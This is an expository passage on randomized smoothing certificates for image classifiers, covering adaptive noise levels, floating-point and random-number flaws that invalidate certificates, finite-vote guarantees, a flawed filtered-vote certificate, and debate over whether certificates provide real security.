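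Sun and colleagues' own method chooses the noise level σ separately for each image. (It shares its name with Xia and colleagues' method of splitting photographs but works differently.) An attack might change the chosen σ, so a first smoothed classifier selects it by vote and certifies a distance within which the choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then classifies the image with that σ and certifies the answer. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Each certificate is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so by the union bound the total failure probability is at most α.

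On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6% of photographs at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. An earlier method with several noise levels reached 41.0% at radius 1.0. But at each of these radii, denoised smoothing with some fixed σ does better. With σ = 0.5 it certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, and with σ = 1.0 it certified 24.0% at 2.0. Adapting the noise is useful if one classifier has to serve both small and large radii, since the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certification with adaptive noise took 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

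Recent papers do not always report high certified accuracy. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reported 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet on ImageNet at a radius of only 0.14, using 2,000 runs per image. For comparison, it quotes 35.0% for a method that uses a different network and derives its guarantee from that network's structure in a single run.

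### Rounding errors and bad random numbers

All these figures assume that the certificates are valid. The proofs treat pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but computers usually store them to only about seven significant digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that rounding can leave a trace of the original image in its noisy copies, and that a classifier can exploit it.

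Their simplest example takes a single number as input. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer it returned 1 for all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

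High dimension makes the problem worse. The half-space theorem works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. Voráček and Hein found that most brightness levels have another level within 2/255 for which at least 1% of the first level's noisy values could never arise from the second. This loss is small for one number, but if it affects half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. Even 100,000 samples would probably contain no such copy, so the votes at one image would provide almost no information about the other.

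Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test set could fake its certificates this way. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they checked.

Their remedy is to round the noisy image to whole brightness levels and to draw those levels directly from random bits, with probabilities computed to high precision. This barely changes the certificates. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the corrected procedure certified 60.0% of 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 60.2% for the usual one. The corrected procedure takes no extra time if the operator draws the noise once and reuses it for every image. With fresh noise for each image, certification on ImageNet took 15 times as long. Reusing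 noise is safe only if nobody who knows the noise can choose the images.

The random bits may also be faulty. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time. A standard method for turning them into Gaussian noise uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one for the sign and the rest for the position within the slice, so altering a single bit in each 64 can distort the noise. The altered generator made robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet it still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. An attacker would have to get the altered code into the operator's software, which Dahiya and colleagues regard as realistic because the US National Security Agency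 once planted a weakness in a standard generator for encryption. Drawing more samples would not expose the problem, since every sample comes from the wrong distribution.

### The vote that users get

A certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the largest true vote share. Maho and colleagues stress that nobody can deploy this classifier. Users get a vote over a finite number of runs, whose result can vary from one query to the next.

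Near the edge of the certified radius, an attack can reduce the chance that each run votes for the correct class to as little as 51%. Cohen and colleagues' Predict procedure would usually abstain in this case. A simple majority vote over 101 runs would be wrong 42% of the time if all the other votes went to a single rival class.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear lead. If the correct class has at least 65% of the votes, a majority vote over 101 runs is wrong at most about once in a thousand times. For σ = 0.5 and a true vote share of 99%, the share stays above 65% for attacks of length up to 0.97, compared with an ordinary radius of 1.16. An operator who uses a small number of runs can therefore have a guarantee for that vote by accepting a radius about a sixth smaller.

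The finite vote also makes reliable attacks slightly harder. By Maho and colleagues' formula, an attacker must go at least 0.1σ past the ideal boundary to overturn a vote of 101 runs 80% of the time. In their experiments, this made little difference to the length of the attacks.

### A certificate computed from filtered votes

A published certificate can also be wrong because it applies the theorem to the wrong quantity. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar found such an error in September 2026 when they audited AuditVotes, a defence that discards noisy copies unless the network gives some class a probability above 0.9, then takes the vote among the rest. The certificate wrongly puts the leading class's share of those votes into the usual radius formula.

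The half-space theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the noise moves. A label's share of the kept votes is a ratio of two probabilities, and an attack can change both. If the filter discards nine noisy copies out of ten and 90% of the rest are labelled "cat", "cat" has a share of 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy passes the filter and is labelled "cat" is only 0.09.

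Khilji and colleagues give an example with one input number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get the label "cat", and values above 1, which get the label "dog". At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the kept values are cats, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the predicted label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. A valid certificate uses the probabilities of passing the filter with each label, which are Φ(−0.9) for "cat" and Φ(−1.1) for "dog". This gives a radius of ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which equals the distance to the boundary.

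They repeated the comparison on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the network that the developers of AuditVotes had released.

| Method (σ = 0.25, radius 0.5) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filtered votes, AuditVotes formula | 60.07% (not valid) |
| Filtered votes, valid certificate | 32.02% |
| Ordinary smoothing, no filter | 39.17% |

The filter appeared to raise certified accuracy by 21 percentage points but lowered it by seven. Khilji and colleagues also searched for attacks on 128 images that they had selected without looking at the network's output. For 12 of these images, they confirmed that the label changed inside the stated radius, at 86% to 99% of its length. The search could have missed other failures, and the 128 images do not give a failure rate for the whole dataset.

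The usual formula still holds if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For filters in general, even a 99% share of the kept votes guarantees no radius, because the answer may change arbitrarily close to x. Taking more samples would not help, because it would only make the estimate of that share more precise.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

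Cullen and colleagues argue that even valid certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. An operator who hears that a model has guaranteed robustness may drop other protections, although the guarantee covers only small changes in a chosen norm. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts, which takes the image outside the guarantee. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A useless classifier that returned the same class for every input, with 75% of the votes, would have a certified radius of 0.67σ everywhere.

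Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the radius can skip the region where no adversarial example exists and start searching beyond it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would help mainly against outsiders who can only submit inputs, since anyone with a copy of the network can add noise and compute the radius.

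Cullen and colleagues think that today an operator can rely only on a certificate's absence, which marks an input as doubtful. That seems too pessimistic when the operator knows a limit on the attack's size, because a certified radius above that limit means the attack has not changed the answer. They accept this conditional guarantee but object that it doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the image is free from attack.

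Zargarbashi and colleagues defend certificates because, unlike heuristic defences, certificates cover every attack within their limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. No such attack can change the network's answer. But the researchers question the amount of computation required, because an operator has to run the network thousands of times on every input even though most inputs are probably clean.

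One proposed test approves or rejects an image after a single noisy run. Its strictness is calibrated on a separate set of images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed the network's answer. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images, while full smoothing approved 70.1%. It used 51 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and one for the test, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing. The 5% limit is an average over images and does not hold for each one, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter could concentrate on those that the test is most likely to approve wrongly.
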